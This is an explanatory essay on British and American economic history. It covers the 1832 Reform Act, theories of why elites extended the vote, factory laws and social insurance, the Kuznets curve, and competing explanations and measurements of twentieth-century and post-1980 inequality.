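The cost of poor relief, criticism from Malthus and other economists, and the Swing riots led the British government to appoint a commission in 1832. Its report produced the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, which grouped parishes into larger unions and weakened farmers' control over relief. The commission wanted healthy adults to get relief only if they entered a workhouse. Historians disagree about how fully local officials complied, but real relief spending per person fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841.

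The new law relieved taxpayers but caused new unrest. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, 2023) describes a wave of riots against it and cites research that found a surge in petty crime among people trying to stay out of the workhouse.

### Why did Parliament widen the vote in 1832?

Before the 1832 Reform Act, Liverpool was the only large industrial city outside London with its own members of Parliament, while some nearly deserted medieval towns had two each. The Act gave seats to the industrial cities and extended the vote to men with a moderate amount of property. The share of English people who could vote grew from 2–3% to 4–6%.

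Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite who controlled Parliament shared power because they feared a revolution and could not prevent one with promises alone. In their model, the poor can threaten revolution only in some years. The rich can offer them money in those years, but nothing forces the rich to keep paying once the threat passes. Extending the vote solves this problem because it lets the poor set taxes themselves in later years. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) calls this a commitment problem in its background paper for that year's economics prize, which the two men shared with Simon Johnson.

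The argument depends on how often the threat returns:

value of promised transfers = T × [1 − β(1 − q)]

T is the most the rich can transfer in a year, q is the chance of a threat in any year, and β is how much people value next year's income relative to this year's. Suppose a poor household earns 10 a year, T is 4 and β is 0.9. A revolution would destroy much of the country's wealth but still leave the household with 13 a year.

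| What the household can expect | Average value per year |
|---|---|
| No transfers | 10 |
| Transfers only under threat, with a threat one year in ten | 10.8 |
| Revolution | 13 |
| Transfers only under threat, with a threat nine years in ten | 13.6 |
| The vote, and so transfers every year | 14 |

In the model in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the rich can respond to the threat of revolution by promising payments to the poor or by extending the vote. If threats are rare, the poor can't trust the promise and prefer revolution, so the rich have to extend the vote. If threats are frequent, the rich will have to keep paying, so the poor can trust the promise and the rich can keep their monopoly of power. A strong workers' movement may therefore win welfare payments rather than votes, which is how the model explains nineteenth-century Germany. The exact dividing line between the two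 cases is less secure than the general argument, because Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction to the paper. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) identifies it as a correction to the model's first proposition, which sets out when rulers choose each option.

Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform, gave Parliament a reason much like the one in the model: "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." But a politician who wants to persuade nervous colleagues has good reason to talk about revolution, whatever his own motives.

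Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether fear changed how people voted. Grey's party, the Whigs, favoured limited reform and the Tories opposed it, so the spring 1831 general election was close to a referendum on the bill. Most of the Swing riots had happened since the previous election, held in the summer of 1830. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the Whigs' results across them, adjusting for earlier support.

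The Whigs and their Radical allies won 42.9% of seats in the average constituency in 1830 and 56.6% in 1831. Each nearby riot was associated with an extra 0.47 percentage points. Constituencies had an average of 9.5 riots nearby, which corresponds to about 4.5 points, or a third of the 13.7-point gain, though Aidt and Franck put the share at about half. They also compared constituencies with more than one riot to similar ones with one or none, and found a difference of about 14 points.

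The instrumental variable was walking time from Sevenoaks in Kent, since the riots had spread from there along the roads. Each extra day's walk was associated with about one fewer riot and a Whig share 2.6 points lower, which implies that each riot raised the share by about 2.5 points. At that rate, riots would have added 24 points to the Whig share, and without them the Whigs would have won only a third of seats. That is hard to believe, because they had won more than that in each of the two previous elections.

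The best evidence that the riots increased support for the Whigs is that they had no relation to election results in 1830, before most of them happened, or in 1835. This means the riots did not simply occur in places that always favoured the Whigs. But Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, re-analysed the data and concluded that the large estimates came from treating every riot as having the same effect everywhere. He rejects the claims that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill and that revolutionary fears drove voters to the Whigs.

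The election was also only one of five points at which the reform could have failed. Earlier, in March 1831, the House of Commons had passed the bill by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) found that peaceful campaigning, political self-interest and, to some extent, violence in towns influenced how members voted, but rural violence did not. The Whig leaders had supported limited reform long before the riots, partly because they expected the new voters to support them.

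Rioting could also have made property owners want better policing. Landowners had long opposed professional police, fearing that the Crown would use them against Parliament. Cox and his colleagues argue that the Whigs removed this objection by putting elected bodies in charge of police funding. In 1835 Parliament required towns to have elected councils and police forces. Towns near the Swing riots then spent about 35% more per person on police than other towns, although the usual margin of error includes no difference. In Cox and his colleagues' account, reform helped the state repress unrest, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson treat it as a concession.

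### A reform that the elite might have wanted

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) explain the extension of the vote without relying on a threat of unrest. They argue that when the electorate is small, politicians can win by giving jobs, pensions and contracts to the voters whose support is in doubt, while everyone else, including most of the elite, gets nothing.

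Suppose there are 100 voters, of whom 40 might change sides, and the government has £100. It can give those 40 voters favours worth £2.50 each, or it can build sewers worth £1.50 to every resident. Favours win more votes. If another 100 voters are added, and 40 of them might also change sides, the £100 buys favours of only £1.25 each, so sewers win more votes. The 60 loyal voters, a majority of the original electorate, gain from the change.

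The growth of industrial cities made sewers and clean water more valuable. Life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years in the 1830s, and cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831–32. Disease spread from poor districts to rich ones, so industrialisation could have encouraged reform by making cities dangerous for people who already had the vote, even if displaced workers had never rioted.

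Later spending fits this account well. Local governments' share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, filtered water, and paved and drained roads. Spending on the poor fell over the same period. The new Parliament cut poor relief within two years of the 1832 reform, which is strange if the elite had widened the vote to promise transfers to the poor. Aidt and Franck reply that the aim was to satisfy middle-class reformers who might otherwise have led the rioters into a revolution. That would explain why the labourers got nothing, but it also makes 1832 a poor example of the bargain in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

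Lizzeri and Persico accept that pressure from people without votes also mattered, and the two explanations are compatible. Fear probably helped the bill through Parliament at a few critical moments, but the interests of the Whigs and the middle class better explain its contents.

### Chartism and the later reforms

The Chartists, who began campaigning in 1838, demanded a secret ballot and a vote for every man, which the 1832 act had refused. Parliament rejected their petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848. After their large London demonstration in April 1848 achieved little, Prince Albert wrote, "We had our revolution yesterday, and it ended in smoke." Most of their demands eventually became law, including the secret ballot in 1872 and votes for all men in 1918, but few of the original campaigners lived to benefit.

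Chartism is hard to reconcile with the theory that threats produce reform, because a mass movement failed to extend the vote even at a time of revolution across Europe. The government may have judged the threat too weak to require a concession, especially since the major towns now had police. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elite acted only when it had to. Lord John Russell proposed further reform several times in the 1850s, arguing that it would prevent a revival of radicalism, but the Commons saw no need for it while the country was calm.

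Parliament extended the vote in 1867, after an economic slump and a riot in London's Hyde Park. The electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and working-class voters became the majority in every urban constituency. Competition between parties also played a part. A Liberal government had fallen in 1866 when its proposal for a smaller extension failed. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives, who had helped to defeat that proposal, then passed the larger one.

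Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that Disraeli extended the vote in 1867 to win elections, since the Conservatives lost the next one. But parties can misjudge voters, and Disraeli limited how many seats moved from the countryside, where his party was strong, to the towns. Public pressure probably made some reform hard to avoid, and party advantage shaped the details.

Comparisons between countries give the threat theory more support. Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied Europe from 1820 to 1938, using revolutions in neighbouring countries as a measure of how threatened rulers felt. When a revolution broke out in another European country, the odds that a government would widen the vote were 75% higher, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. An increase of that size would raise a 4% chance of reform in a given year to about 7%. Fear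 may not be the whole explanation, because news from abroad could also have encouraged local reformers.

Industrialisation alone predicts reform less well. Aidt and Franck's earlier study of voting on the 1832 bill, *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, found only limited support for the theory that economic modernisation leads to democracy.

### Factory laws, unions and insurance

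Workers gained some protection before they could vote. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited older children's hours and created inspectors to enforce the rules. An act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. Water-powered spinning mills had employed children since the 1770s, so effective protection took about sixty years.

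Divisions among the rich helped Britain's laws limiting factory hours to pass. Workers campaigned for shorter hours alongside clergymen and Tory landowners, and many of the landowners disliked the manufacturers who would bear the cost. The laws cost taxpayers only a few inspectors' salaries, so Parliament could pass them in the same years that it was cutting poor relief.

Parliament lifted the ban on trade unions in 1824 but restricted their activities in 1825. Unions gained secure legal status only in 1871, and the right to picket peacefully in 1875. By then many of their members had the vote, and both parties were competing for it. Lizzeri and Persico suggest that these legal changes probably raised wages, which would be a form of redistribution that does not appear in public budgets. Such reforms did not require democracy, since Napoleon III's authoritarian government legalised strikes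 in France in the 1860s.

Germany introduced social insurance first. Under Chancellor Otto von Bismarck, it created compulsory sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and old-age and disability pensions in 1889. Britain had industrialised earlier but had no national sickness insurance until 1911, so a country's level of industry clearly did not determine when it acted.

Bismarck's motives were largely political. Germany had the largest socialist party in Europe, and he had banned its organisations in 1878. He meant insurance to win workers over to the state while the ban weakened their leaders. All men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, but parliament could not appoint ministers, and landowners controlled much of the rural vote. Acemoglu and Robinson see this as a case where the frequent threat of unrest made the promise of welfare credible without a real transfer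 of power.

The German case supports the idea that governments used welfare to prevent unrest, but it fits the model only loosely. Workers and employers funded most of the insurance through contributions, so it moved much less money from rich to poor than the transfers in the model would. It also did not win workers over. The socialists became the largest party in the German parliament in 1912, and the monarchy fell in the revolution that followed defeat in the First World War.

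### Did spending grow with the electorate?

In Britain, spending on the poor at first shrank as the electorate grew. It fell from 2.66% of GDP in 1821, when hardly any workers could vote, to 0.70% in 1881, when many could. Local officials made relief harsher again in the 1870s, soon after urban workers had gained the vote. The number of people receiving relief at home fell by a third between 1871 and 1876.

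One reason is that the new voters did not control relief. Lizzeri and Persico note that local government widened its electorate roughly in step with Parliament, except for the bodies in charge of welfare. Many workers had also come to regard relief as shameful, and those who could afford it joined unions or mutual insurance clubs instead. They may have wanted something from the state other than a more generous Poor Law.

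Public schooling expanded before cash payments did. The British Parliament committed itself to universal elementary education in 1870 and made it free in 1891. Acemoglu and Robinson report that school enrolment among ten-year-olds rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% by 1900. This is some of their best evidence that extending the vote led to redistribution, though employers also wanted educated workers.

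Large welfare programmes came later. Parliament introduced pensions for poor people over 70 in 1908, and sickness and unemployment insurance in 1911. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, but the First World War accounts for some of that increase. According to Lindert's data, cited by Acemoglu and Robinson, redistribution in Sweden was negligible until about 1920 and then jumped, shortly after the country became fully democratic. A wider electorate seems to have made a large welfare state more likely in these countries, but often only decades later and with help from war and party competition.

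These programmes came too late for the people whom the early machines displaced. Britain introduced unemployment insurance about ninety years after handloom weavers' pay collapsed. Even earlier, it would have done little for the weavers, because it paid people who had lost their jobs, and most weavers still had work but earned much less.

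## Did inequality rise in every industrialising country, and why did it later fall?

In *Economic Growth and Income Inequality* (1955), the American economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality widens when a country begins to industrialise, levels off for a while, and then narrows, a pattern now called the Kuznets curve. He dated the widening to about 1780–1850 in England, 1840–1890 in the United States and the 1840s to the 1890s in Germany. If he was right, new technology widens gaps for only a few generations.

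Kuznets had almost no data on the early rise in inequality. His figures covered the US, the United Kingdom and parts of Germany, mostly after 1875, and they showed inequality holding steady and then falling. The richest 5% of American families received 31% of income in 1929 and 20% just after the Second World War. His only figures for an earlier rise came from Prussia, and he put them in a footnote because he couldn't judge how reliable they were. He described the paper as perhaps "5 per cent empirical information and 95 per cent speculation", and admitted that wishful thinking might have influenced some of it.

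Kuznets's explanation was that as a country industrialises, people leave farming for other work, mostly in cities, where average pay is higher and incomes are more unequal. At first only a few people move, and they earn more than everyone else. Later most people have moved, and too few farmers remain to affect overall inequality much. This explanation did not involve machines replacing workers. Kuznets worked through an example in which people outside farming earn twice as much on average as farmers. The top two rows of the table show the gap, in percentage points, between the income shares of the richest fifth and the poorest fifth.

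| Share of people in farming | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap if incomes are equally unequal in both sectors | 23.7 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 23.9 | 20.2 |
| Gap if incomes are more unequal outside farming | 28.3 | 35.4 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 33.8 |
| Poorest fifth's share of income in the second case | 9.3% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

In the second, more realistic case, the gap hardly narrows again, and the poorest fifth's share of income almost halves. In the actual figures, however, the share of the poorest two-fifths of American families rose from less than 14% in 1929 to 18% after the war. Kuznets concluded that poorer people in the cities must have gained on richer ones. He thought that people born in a city could organise and adapt better than newcomers from the countryside, and that they won protective laws as their political power grew. So even in his account, the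 move out of farming was not enough to bring inequality down.

### The United States from 1774 to 1929

American tax records start too late to cover the period when Kuznets expected inequality to rise. In *American Incomes 1650-1870*, Lindert and Williamson (2014) instead built social tables like those Allen used for Britain. They sorted Americans by occupation and region, then estimated what each group earned from work and property. They call their estimates "controlled conjectures" because they had to make assumptions where records were missing. By these estimates, income inequality rose as much between 1774 and 1860 as it did from the late 1970s to the early 2010s.

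The American colonies were unusually equal. According to Lindert and Williamson's later summary, the richest 1% received 8.5% of income in 1774, counting enslaved people, compared with more than 20% today. Land was plentiful, so workers had little reason to crowd into towns. Geloso (2016), reviewing their book in *Inequality, Capital and Many Other Things in the 21st Century (and Before)*, notes that an unskilled worker in a northern city earned only 7.1% more than one in the countryside. By 1850 the Gini coefficient had risen by 13.6% in New England, 18.9% in the Middle Atlantic states and 23.7% in the South.

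City pay pulled ahead of farm pay, skilled pay ahead of unskilled pay, and the North ahead of the South, while the gap between free and enslaved people also grew. Property's share of income did not surge, so most of the rise in inequality came from gaps among workers and regions rather than from the class gap. Slavery makes the totals hard to interpret, because Lindert and Williamson count enslaved people's consumption as income, but inequality also rises when they leave enslaved people out.

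Most of the rise in American inequality came before the country had many factories, and inequality did not rise further in the decades when factories spread fastest. By Allen's figures, 53% of American workers were still in agriculture in 1869 and only 19% were in manufacturing. Lindert and Williamson find that inequality was already high in 1870 and stayed level until the First World War. Tax records then show it staying high through the 1920s, with a brief peak in 1929. This timing does not fit the account of Kuznets, who thought American inequality had widened mainly after 1870.

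Inequality can also level off because opposing forces offset each other, so a flat national figure does not prove that the new factories had no effect. After 1870, immigration pushed down unskilled pay, which tended to widen gaps. At the same time, capital inflows supported wages, and incomes in the North, Midwest and West were converging.

### Europe before 1914

The European evidence is thinner. The table combines Kuznets's figures with those of Lindert and Williamson.

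| Place | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Gini coefficient | 0.52 (1759) | 0.59 (1802) |
| United Kingdom | Top 5% income share | 46% (1880) | 43% (about 1912) |
| Prussia | Top 5% income share | 21% (1854) | 25% (1875) |
| Prussia, another series | Top 5% income share | 26% (1875) | 30% (1913) |
| Saxony | Top 5% income share | 34% (1880) | 33% (1913) |
| Holland, then the Netherlands | Gini coefficient | 0.61 (1732) | 0.56 (1909) |

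Britain fits the Kuznets curve fairly well, since Allen's social tables also show inequality rising and then falling. Prussia supports the rising half of the curve, since the share of the poorest 90% fell from 73% in 1854 to 65% in 1875, while railways and heavy industry were spreading. But in Saxony, one of the most industrial parts of Germany, the distribution hardly changed between 1880 and 1913. Kuznets warned that his data were too rough for differences of two or three percentage points to mean anything, so little can be read into the Saxon figures or the slight British decline.

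The longest records for France and Sweden are of what people owned when they died. They show that wealth became more concentrated in both countries during the nineteenth century. In Sweden this rise had begun by the mid-eighteenth century, long before the country had many factories. Because the records measure wealth rather than income, they provide little evidence of how wages were changing.

England and Holland were already very unequal before they industrialised. England's Gini coefficient was 0.52 in 1759, before the first cotton mill opened, and part of its later rise to 0.59 must have come from food prices, rents and war rather than from machines. Holland was more unequal in 1732, when its economy depended on trade, farming and handicrafts, than the Netherlands was in 1909. Colonial America was far more equal than England or Holland, largely because it had so much land. Industrialisation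 seems to have raised inequality in some countries that started out fairly equal, but it was not necessary for high inequality and did not always increase it.

### How far did inequality fall?

From the 1910s to the 1970s, the income share of the richest 1% fell sharply in almost every country with suitable records, and the share of the poorer half rose. Lindert and Williamson call this the Great Levelling. Technology kept advancing throughout. Between 1879 and 1914, the average American ironworks had already increased its horsepower almost tenfold and its output almost fifteenfold, while its workforce grew only from 122 to 183. Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, and factories and homes switched to electric power over the next few decades.

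Economists agree that American inequality fell but disagree about when and by how much. In the standard tax-based series, which Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez published in 2003, inequality stays high until about 1940 and falls sharply during the Second World War. Geloso, Magness and colleagues concluded in *How Pronounced is the U-Curve?* (2022) that this series overstates inequality before 1960 and exaggerates the wartime fall. They think the Great Depression of the 1930s reduced inequality more than the war did.

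The disagreement arises partly because few Americans filed tax returns before 1940, usually less than 10% of those with incomes. Researchers therefore have to estimate, for example, how many married couples earned too little to file. Piketty and Saez based that adjustment on a sample of returns from 1942, when many men were away at war. Geloso and his colleagues used a larger sample from 1941 and got adjustments about half the size. Tax evasion also affects the data, as employers did not withhold tax from pay before 1943. *Pareto's Limits* (Geloso and Toda, 2024) cites an estimate, based on states that strictly enforced their own income taxes, that the tax data overstate inequality before 1943 by about 18%.

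Geloso and Toda also question how researchers read the old tax tables, which report only the number of people in each income band and their total income. In 1920, 10.9% of potential taxpayers reported at least $2,000, and 4.8% reported at least $3,000. To estimate the income of the top 10%, researchers assume that high incomes follow a mathematical curve called a Pareto distribution. For 1920, this puts the cut-off for the top 10% at about $2,100 and the average income above it at about $4,500. But the assumption works less well when no band starts near the top 10% or when the tables have few bands, and the number of bands fell in the early 1940s.

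Their alternative method makes no such assumption about the curve. They tested both methods on the years 1966–95, for which the true figures can be calculated from individual tax records. For the top 10%, the new method's average squared error was half that of the old one, though the two did about equally well for the top 1%. Applied to the earlier tables, the new method gives higher inequality from the 1940s to the 1960s. On this view, American inequality fell and then rose again over the century, but both changes were smaller than the old method suggests.

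The Depression's role in reducing inequality is less certain than the problems with the tax data. In his 2016 review, Geloso himself called a large fall in inequality during the Depression debatable, and cited a 1946 study that found a rise. Incomes were also collapsing in those years. If the rich lose half their income and the poor lose a third, inequality falls even though both groups are poorer.

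### The race between education and technology

The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz attribute much of the narrowing of pay gaps among workers to the spread of schooling. In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), they argue that new technology raised the demand for educated workers throughout the twentieth century, while the rate at which schools supplied them changed. American high schools expanded quickly early in the century, so educated workers became less scarce and their pay advantage shrank.

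Their argument relies on a simple account of supply and demand:

change in skilled pay relative to unskilled pay = (growth in relative demand for skill − growth in relative supply of skill) ÷ elasticity of substitution

Suppose that high-school graduates earn 50% more than other workers. Over a decade, new machines and offices raise the demand for graduates relative to other workers by 20%, while schools raise their relative supply by 40%. With an elasticity of 2, graduates' relative pay falls by about 10%, which cuts their premium from 50% to about 35%. If schools had raised the relative supply by only 10%, the same technology would have raised the premium to about 58%. Technology can therefore favour skilled workers for a century while the skill premium falls in some decades and rises in others.

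A weakness of the formula is that nobody can observe the demand for skill directly. Economists usually infer it from changes in pay and supply, so some rate of demand growth will fit any decade. Independent evidence about the work itself therefore matters. Goldin and Katz found that early in the century, factory production workers with more schooling earned more, which suggests that employers valued schooling.

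Allen doubts that mass production needed educated workers. Before Ford's assembly line, skilled machinists used general-purpose tools and had to decide where to cut and how deep to drill. Ford bought specialised machines with those settings built in, so immigrants who had never worked with metal could operate them. These operators did not need the high school geometry that a craftsman could use to lay out his work. Allen suggests that employers may have valued high school because it taught people to follow instructions and fit into a routine.

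Both accounts could be right about different workers. Skilled craftsmen fell from about 40% of the American manufacturing workforce in 1850 to about 15% in 2010, with most of the decline before 1940. Over the same period, manufacturers hired many more managers and clerks to plan and supervise work and keep accounts. Mass production could therefore reduce the need for skill on the factory floor while increasing the need for schooling in the office. Education is a good explanation for the shrinking gap between clerks and labourers, but a weaker one for the rising pay of assembly-line workers.

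### Unions

Trade unions are a better explanation for assembly-line pay. American unions mostly represented skilled craftsmen until the 1930s, when new labour laws helped them organise factory workers. Inequality fell as unions grew and rose again as they shrank, but the timing alone doesn't show that unions were responsible. The official surveys of union membership start only in 1973, when unions were already in decline.

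Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, found earlier records of union membership in opinion polls. Gallup had often asked people whether anyone in their household belonged to a union, and the team combined more than 500 surveys from 1936 to 1986, with about 980,000 responses. Between 11% and 15% of households had a union member in the late 1930s. The share roughly doubled during the Second World War and peaked in the early 1950s.

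Union households had incomes 10–20% higher than similar households without a member. This advantage was about four percentage points smaller for each extra year of schooling. At the unions' peak, their members were less educated than other workers and more likely to be non-white. Unions therefore raised pay most for people who would otherwise have earned little.

To estimate unions' overall effect on inequality, Farber and his colleagues calculated what incomes would have been if union households had earned the same as similar non-union ones. The Gini coefficient would have been 0.025 higher at the unions' peak. By this estimate, the growth of unions explains just over a quarter of the fall in the Gini between 1936 and 1968. Farber and his colleagues assumed that unions did not affect non-members' pay, and that union members did not differ from other workers in some hidden way that raised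 their incomes.

Two government decisions provide a stronger test of whether unions reduced inequality. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave workers a legal right to organise, and during the Second World War the National War Labor Board promoted unions at firms with defence contracts. These policies applied nationally but affected some states more than others because of the industries already there. In the states most affected, union membership rose permanently and inequality fell. Military orders alone do not seem to explain this. The Korean War also brought defence work, but without official support for unions, and it neither increased union membership nor reduced inequality.

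Other studies have compared workplaces where unions narrowly won a recognition vote with those where they narrowly lost, and have found little effect on wages. Farber and his colleagues reply that most union workplaces had organised earlier, and that workers probably vote for a union by a wide margin when they expect it to gain them a lot. Narrow victories would then understate what a typical union achieved. Their evidence is the strongest for any single cause of the fall in American inequality, but other causes account for almost three-quarters of that fall, or less if unions also raised pay at non-union firms.

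### War, taxes and lost fortunes

Schools and unions don't easily explain why the share going to the very rich fell so much. Kuznets would have expected it to keep rising, because the top 5% of Americans did almost two-thirds of individual saving and so should have owned more and more of the country's property. Piketty also argues, in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, that inherited fortunes tend to grow faster than other people's incomes when the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate. In his account, the two world wars, the Depression and the taxes that followed interrupted this process. The historian Walter Scheidel goes further in *The Great Leveler* (2017), arguing that throughout history only catastrophes such as mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague have reduced inequality by much.

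Kuznets's British figures support the view that war was a major reason inequality fell. The top 5% received 43% of income just before the First World War, 33% in 1929, 31% in 1938 and 24% in 1947. Seventeen points of this 19-point fall came in the two intervals that included a world war, although the first also included a decade of peace. Wars destroyed property, and the inflation that came with them reduced the value of savings in bonds. Governments also controlled rents and kept interest rates low to make their debts cheaper, which cut the income of people who lived off property.

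War and inflation wiped out many large fortunes in Germany, and inequality there fell fairly sharply between 1913 and the 1920s. But it began to return to its pre-war level during the Depression of the 1930s. War alone is a poor explanation for the large fall in top incomes in Sweden, which fought in neither world war.

Taxes could explain why fortunes did not recover after 1945. The income shares quoted here are measured before tax, so redistribution alone would not change them. But high taxes can still reduce the pre-tax share of the rich by leaving them with less to save and invest, or by giving them less reason to bargain for enormous salaries. High taxes can also make the rich look poorer than they are. Some American critics of the standard series argue that when personal tax rates were high, owners left profits in their companies, where they did not appear as personal income.

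Ordinary workers also paid for the war. In 1929 a single American paid no income tax on the first $1,500 of income, and the lowest rate was 0.375%. By 1943 the exemption was $500 and the lowest rate was 19%. Geloso and Toda point out that nobody has estimated American after-tax inequality for years before 1960, so the effect of wartime taxes on the gap in spending power is unknown.

New technology may have helped to shrink old fortunes. Kuznets argued that in a fast-changing economy, wealth invested in older industries becomes a smaller share of the total, and that the heirs of one generation's great entrepreneurs rarely lead the industries of the next. This would stop particular families from pulling ever further ahead, but it doesn't explain a fall in the share of the top 5% as a group, because newly rich families would replace the old ones.

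### Demand for factory labour

Allen puts more weight on the number of jobs that factories created. Between 1850 and 1950 the American population grew from 23 million to 152 million, and farmers settled the West. These people wanted manufactured goods, including new ones such as cars and electrical appliances. Employment of production workers grew until 1979, apart from the Depression and smaller downturns. Firms had to compete for workers, so wages rose even as firms found ways to use less labour in each factory.

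Employment growth in Britain depended heavily on new products. Between 1911 and 1971, the textile and clothing industries lost almost 1.4 million jobs, while employment in vehicles, electrical engineering and chemicals grew from about 417,000 to 2.1 million. Manufacturing as a whole gained almost 2.4 million jobs. In the task model's terms, new tasks more than offset the displacement effect. Lindert and Williamson add that automation itself was slower in this period, which is hard to reconcile with Allen's description of mass production. They may mean automation's effect on the least skilled workers, who were more often hired than replaced under Ford's methods.

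Strong demand for labour explains why technology didn't widen the class gap, but not why incomes became more equal. American wages kept up with output from about 1870 to 1914, but inequality stayed at about the same high level. Something else must have changed around the time of the First World War to favour lower-paid workers.

Allen attributes part of the fall in American inequality to immigration law. Before the war, anyone could move from Europe to the US, and farm labourers from southern and eastern Europe kept unskilled pay down while skilled pay rose. After Congress restricted immigration in 1921, employers could no longer rely on these immigrants to fill new jobs, and unskilled pay began to catch up. By 1940 American factory operatives and labourers earned 25–50% more than skilled workers in Britain. Goldin and Katz dispute how much immigration had held down unskilled pay before the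 restrictions. The theory also can't explain why inequality fell in Britain, which had no mass immigration to stop.

These explanations mostly concern different gaps, so they can all be true. Schooling affected the skill premium, while unions and immigration limits raised the pay of less skilled workers. Lost fortunes and taxes reduced the gap between owners and everyone else. Lindert and Williamson also credit tight financial regulation in the US, which held down pay in finance and investors' returns for half a century after the 1929 crash. Only the union estimate rests on a convincing test of cause and effect, and no study has measured all these forces together, so their relative importance remains uncertain.

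Settling the dispute over when American inequality fell could help explain why it fell. If most of the fall came between 1929 and 1941, losses on shares and other investments would matter more and wartime taxes less. Unions could still have played a part, since they began to grow in the late 1930s. Schooling would explain a slower decline better than a sudden collapse in the 1930s or 1940s.

### Is there a fixed cycle?

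The Kuznets curve could be reconciled with the renewed rise in inequality after the 1970s if each industrial revolution brings its own curve. Computers would then have started a second one, and inequality should eventually fall again as more workers benefit from them. Allen's history of Britain and America since 1620 is long enough to test this idea roughly. The table sets his four phases beside the inequality estimates already described.

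| Phase | What changed | Wages and output per worker | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1620–1770 | Hand manufacturing spread through the English countryside | Both rose | High in England by 1759 |
| 1770–1867 | Factories replaced hand trades | Average wage stalled until about 1840 | Rose in England to 1802 and in the US to 1860 |
| 1867–1973 | Factories grew and made new products | Rose together | Steady or mixed until 1914, then fell |
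| 1973–2020 | Services replaced factories | Wages lagged, especially in the US | Rose |

Britain between 1620 and 1770 is an early case of growth that reached many workers. Output per worker rose by half, and English wages became some of the highest in the world. Merchants paid people to spin, weave and knit at home, and sold the goods across Europe and in the growing empire. By the end of the period, farming supported only 45% of the English population, compared with about three-quarters in 1500. New machines explain little of these changes, which Allen attributes mainly to trade, colonies and naval power.

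Good and bad phases alternate in the table, but not regularly. They lasted about 150, 100, 105 and 50 years, and Allen chose their boundaries after seeing what had happened. Four phases are also too few to establish a cycle, and Allen does not claim there is one. In his account, wages fall behind when a new system displaces an old one, which need not happen at regular intervals.

Wage growth also did not consistently coincide with rising or falling inequality. England was very unequal in 1759, after more than a century of rising wages. American inequality rose between 1800 and 1860, when the country was still mostly agricultural, and then held steady through 45 years of rapid industrialisation. Wages grew with output throughout the 1867–1973 phase, which included both that plateau and the later fall in inequality known as the Great Levelling.

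History therefore gives little reason to expect inequality to fall again simply because a technology matures. Lindert and Williamson reject the idea of any fundamental law and attribute the rises and falls in American inequality to irregular changes in population growth, education, trade, financial regulation and labour-saving technology. Several of the changes that narrowed gaps after 1914 were political decisions, such as the immigration limits of 1921 and the Wagner Act of 1935, which governments could have made earlier, later or not at all.

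## How much of the rise in inequality since 1980 came from computers and robots?

Technology probably explains much of the growth in pay gaps between Americans with more and less schooling. Its role in the rise of top incomes is much less clear.

Around 1980, American college graduates earned a little under 50% more than high-school graduates. By 2008 they earned almost twice as much, according to Daron Acemoglu and David Autor's survey *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011). The gap grew partly because pay at the bottom fell. The real earnings of men who had not finished high school dropped by about 15% between 1980 and 2016, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo.

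The gap between workers and owners widened later. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated that the share of nonfarm businesses' output paid to workers averaged about 64% from 1947 to 2000, then fell to about 58% by 2010. Top incomes also rose, but economists disagree about how much.

### How much did top incomes rise?

Two teams have used the same tax returns to estimate what share of national income goes to the richest 1% of Americans. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman find a large rise in that share, while *Income Inequality in the United States* (Auten and Splinter, 2024) finds a much smaller one. *Measuring Income Inequality* (Gale, Sabelhaus and Thorpe) compares the two results.

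| Top 1% share of national income | Piketty, Saez and Zucman | Auten and Splinter |
|---|---|---|
| Before tax, 1960 | 13% | 10% |
| Before tax, 2019 | 19% | 14% |
| After taxes and benefits, 1960 | 9% | 8% |
| After taxes and benefits, 2019 | 15% | 9% |

The teams disagree because much of national income never appears on a tax return. Employers' payments for health insurance are exempt, for example, and some people hide what they earn. Clarke and Kopczuk (2025) point out in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality* that the part on tax returns is shrinking, so researchers have to assume more about who receives the rest.

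The two teams disagree most about business profits. Many American businesses pay no corporate tax, and their owners pay personal tax on the profits instead. More than half of this income goes untaxed. Piketty and his colleagues assume that the untaxed profits belong to the same people as the taxed ones. Auten and Splinter rely on tax audits, which suggest that more of the hidden income belongs to middle-income people. Gale and colleagues attribute 2 points of the 6-point gap between the teams' estimates for 2014 to this choice.

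Audits are a weak guide to how much income the rich hide, because the rich can afford schemes that auditors don't detect. Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"*, note that audits miss two-thirds of estimated under-reporting. Auten and Splinter's result therefore depends on their assumption about who does the undetected cheating.

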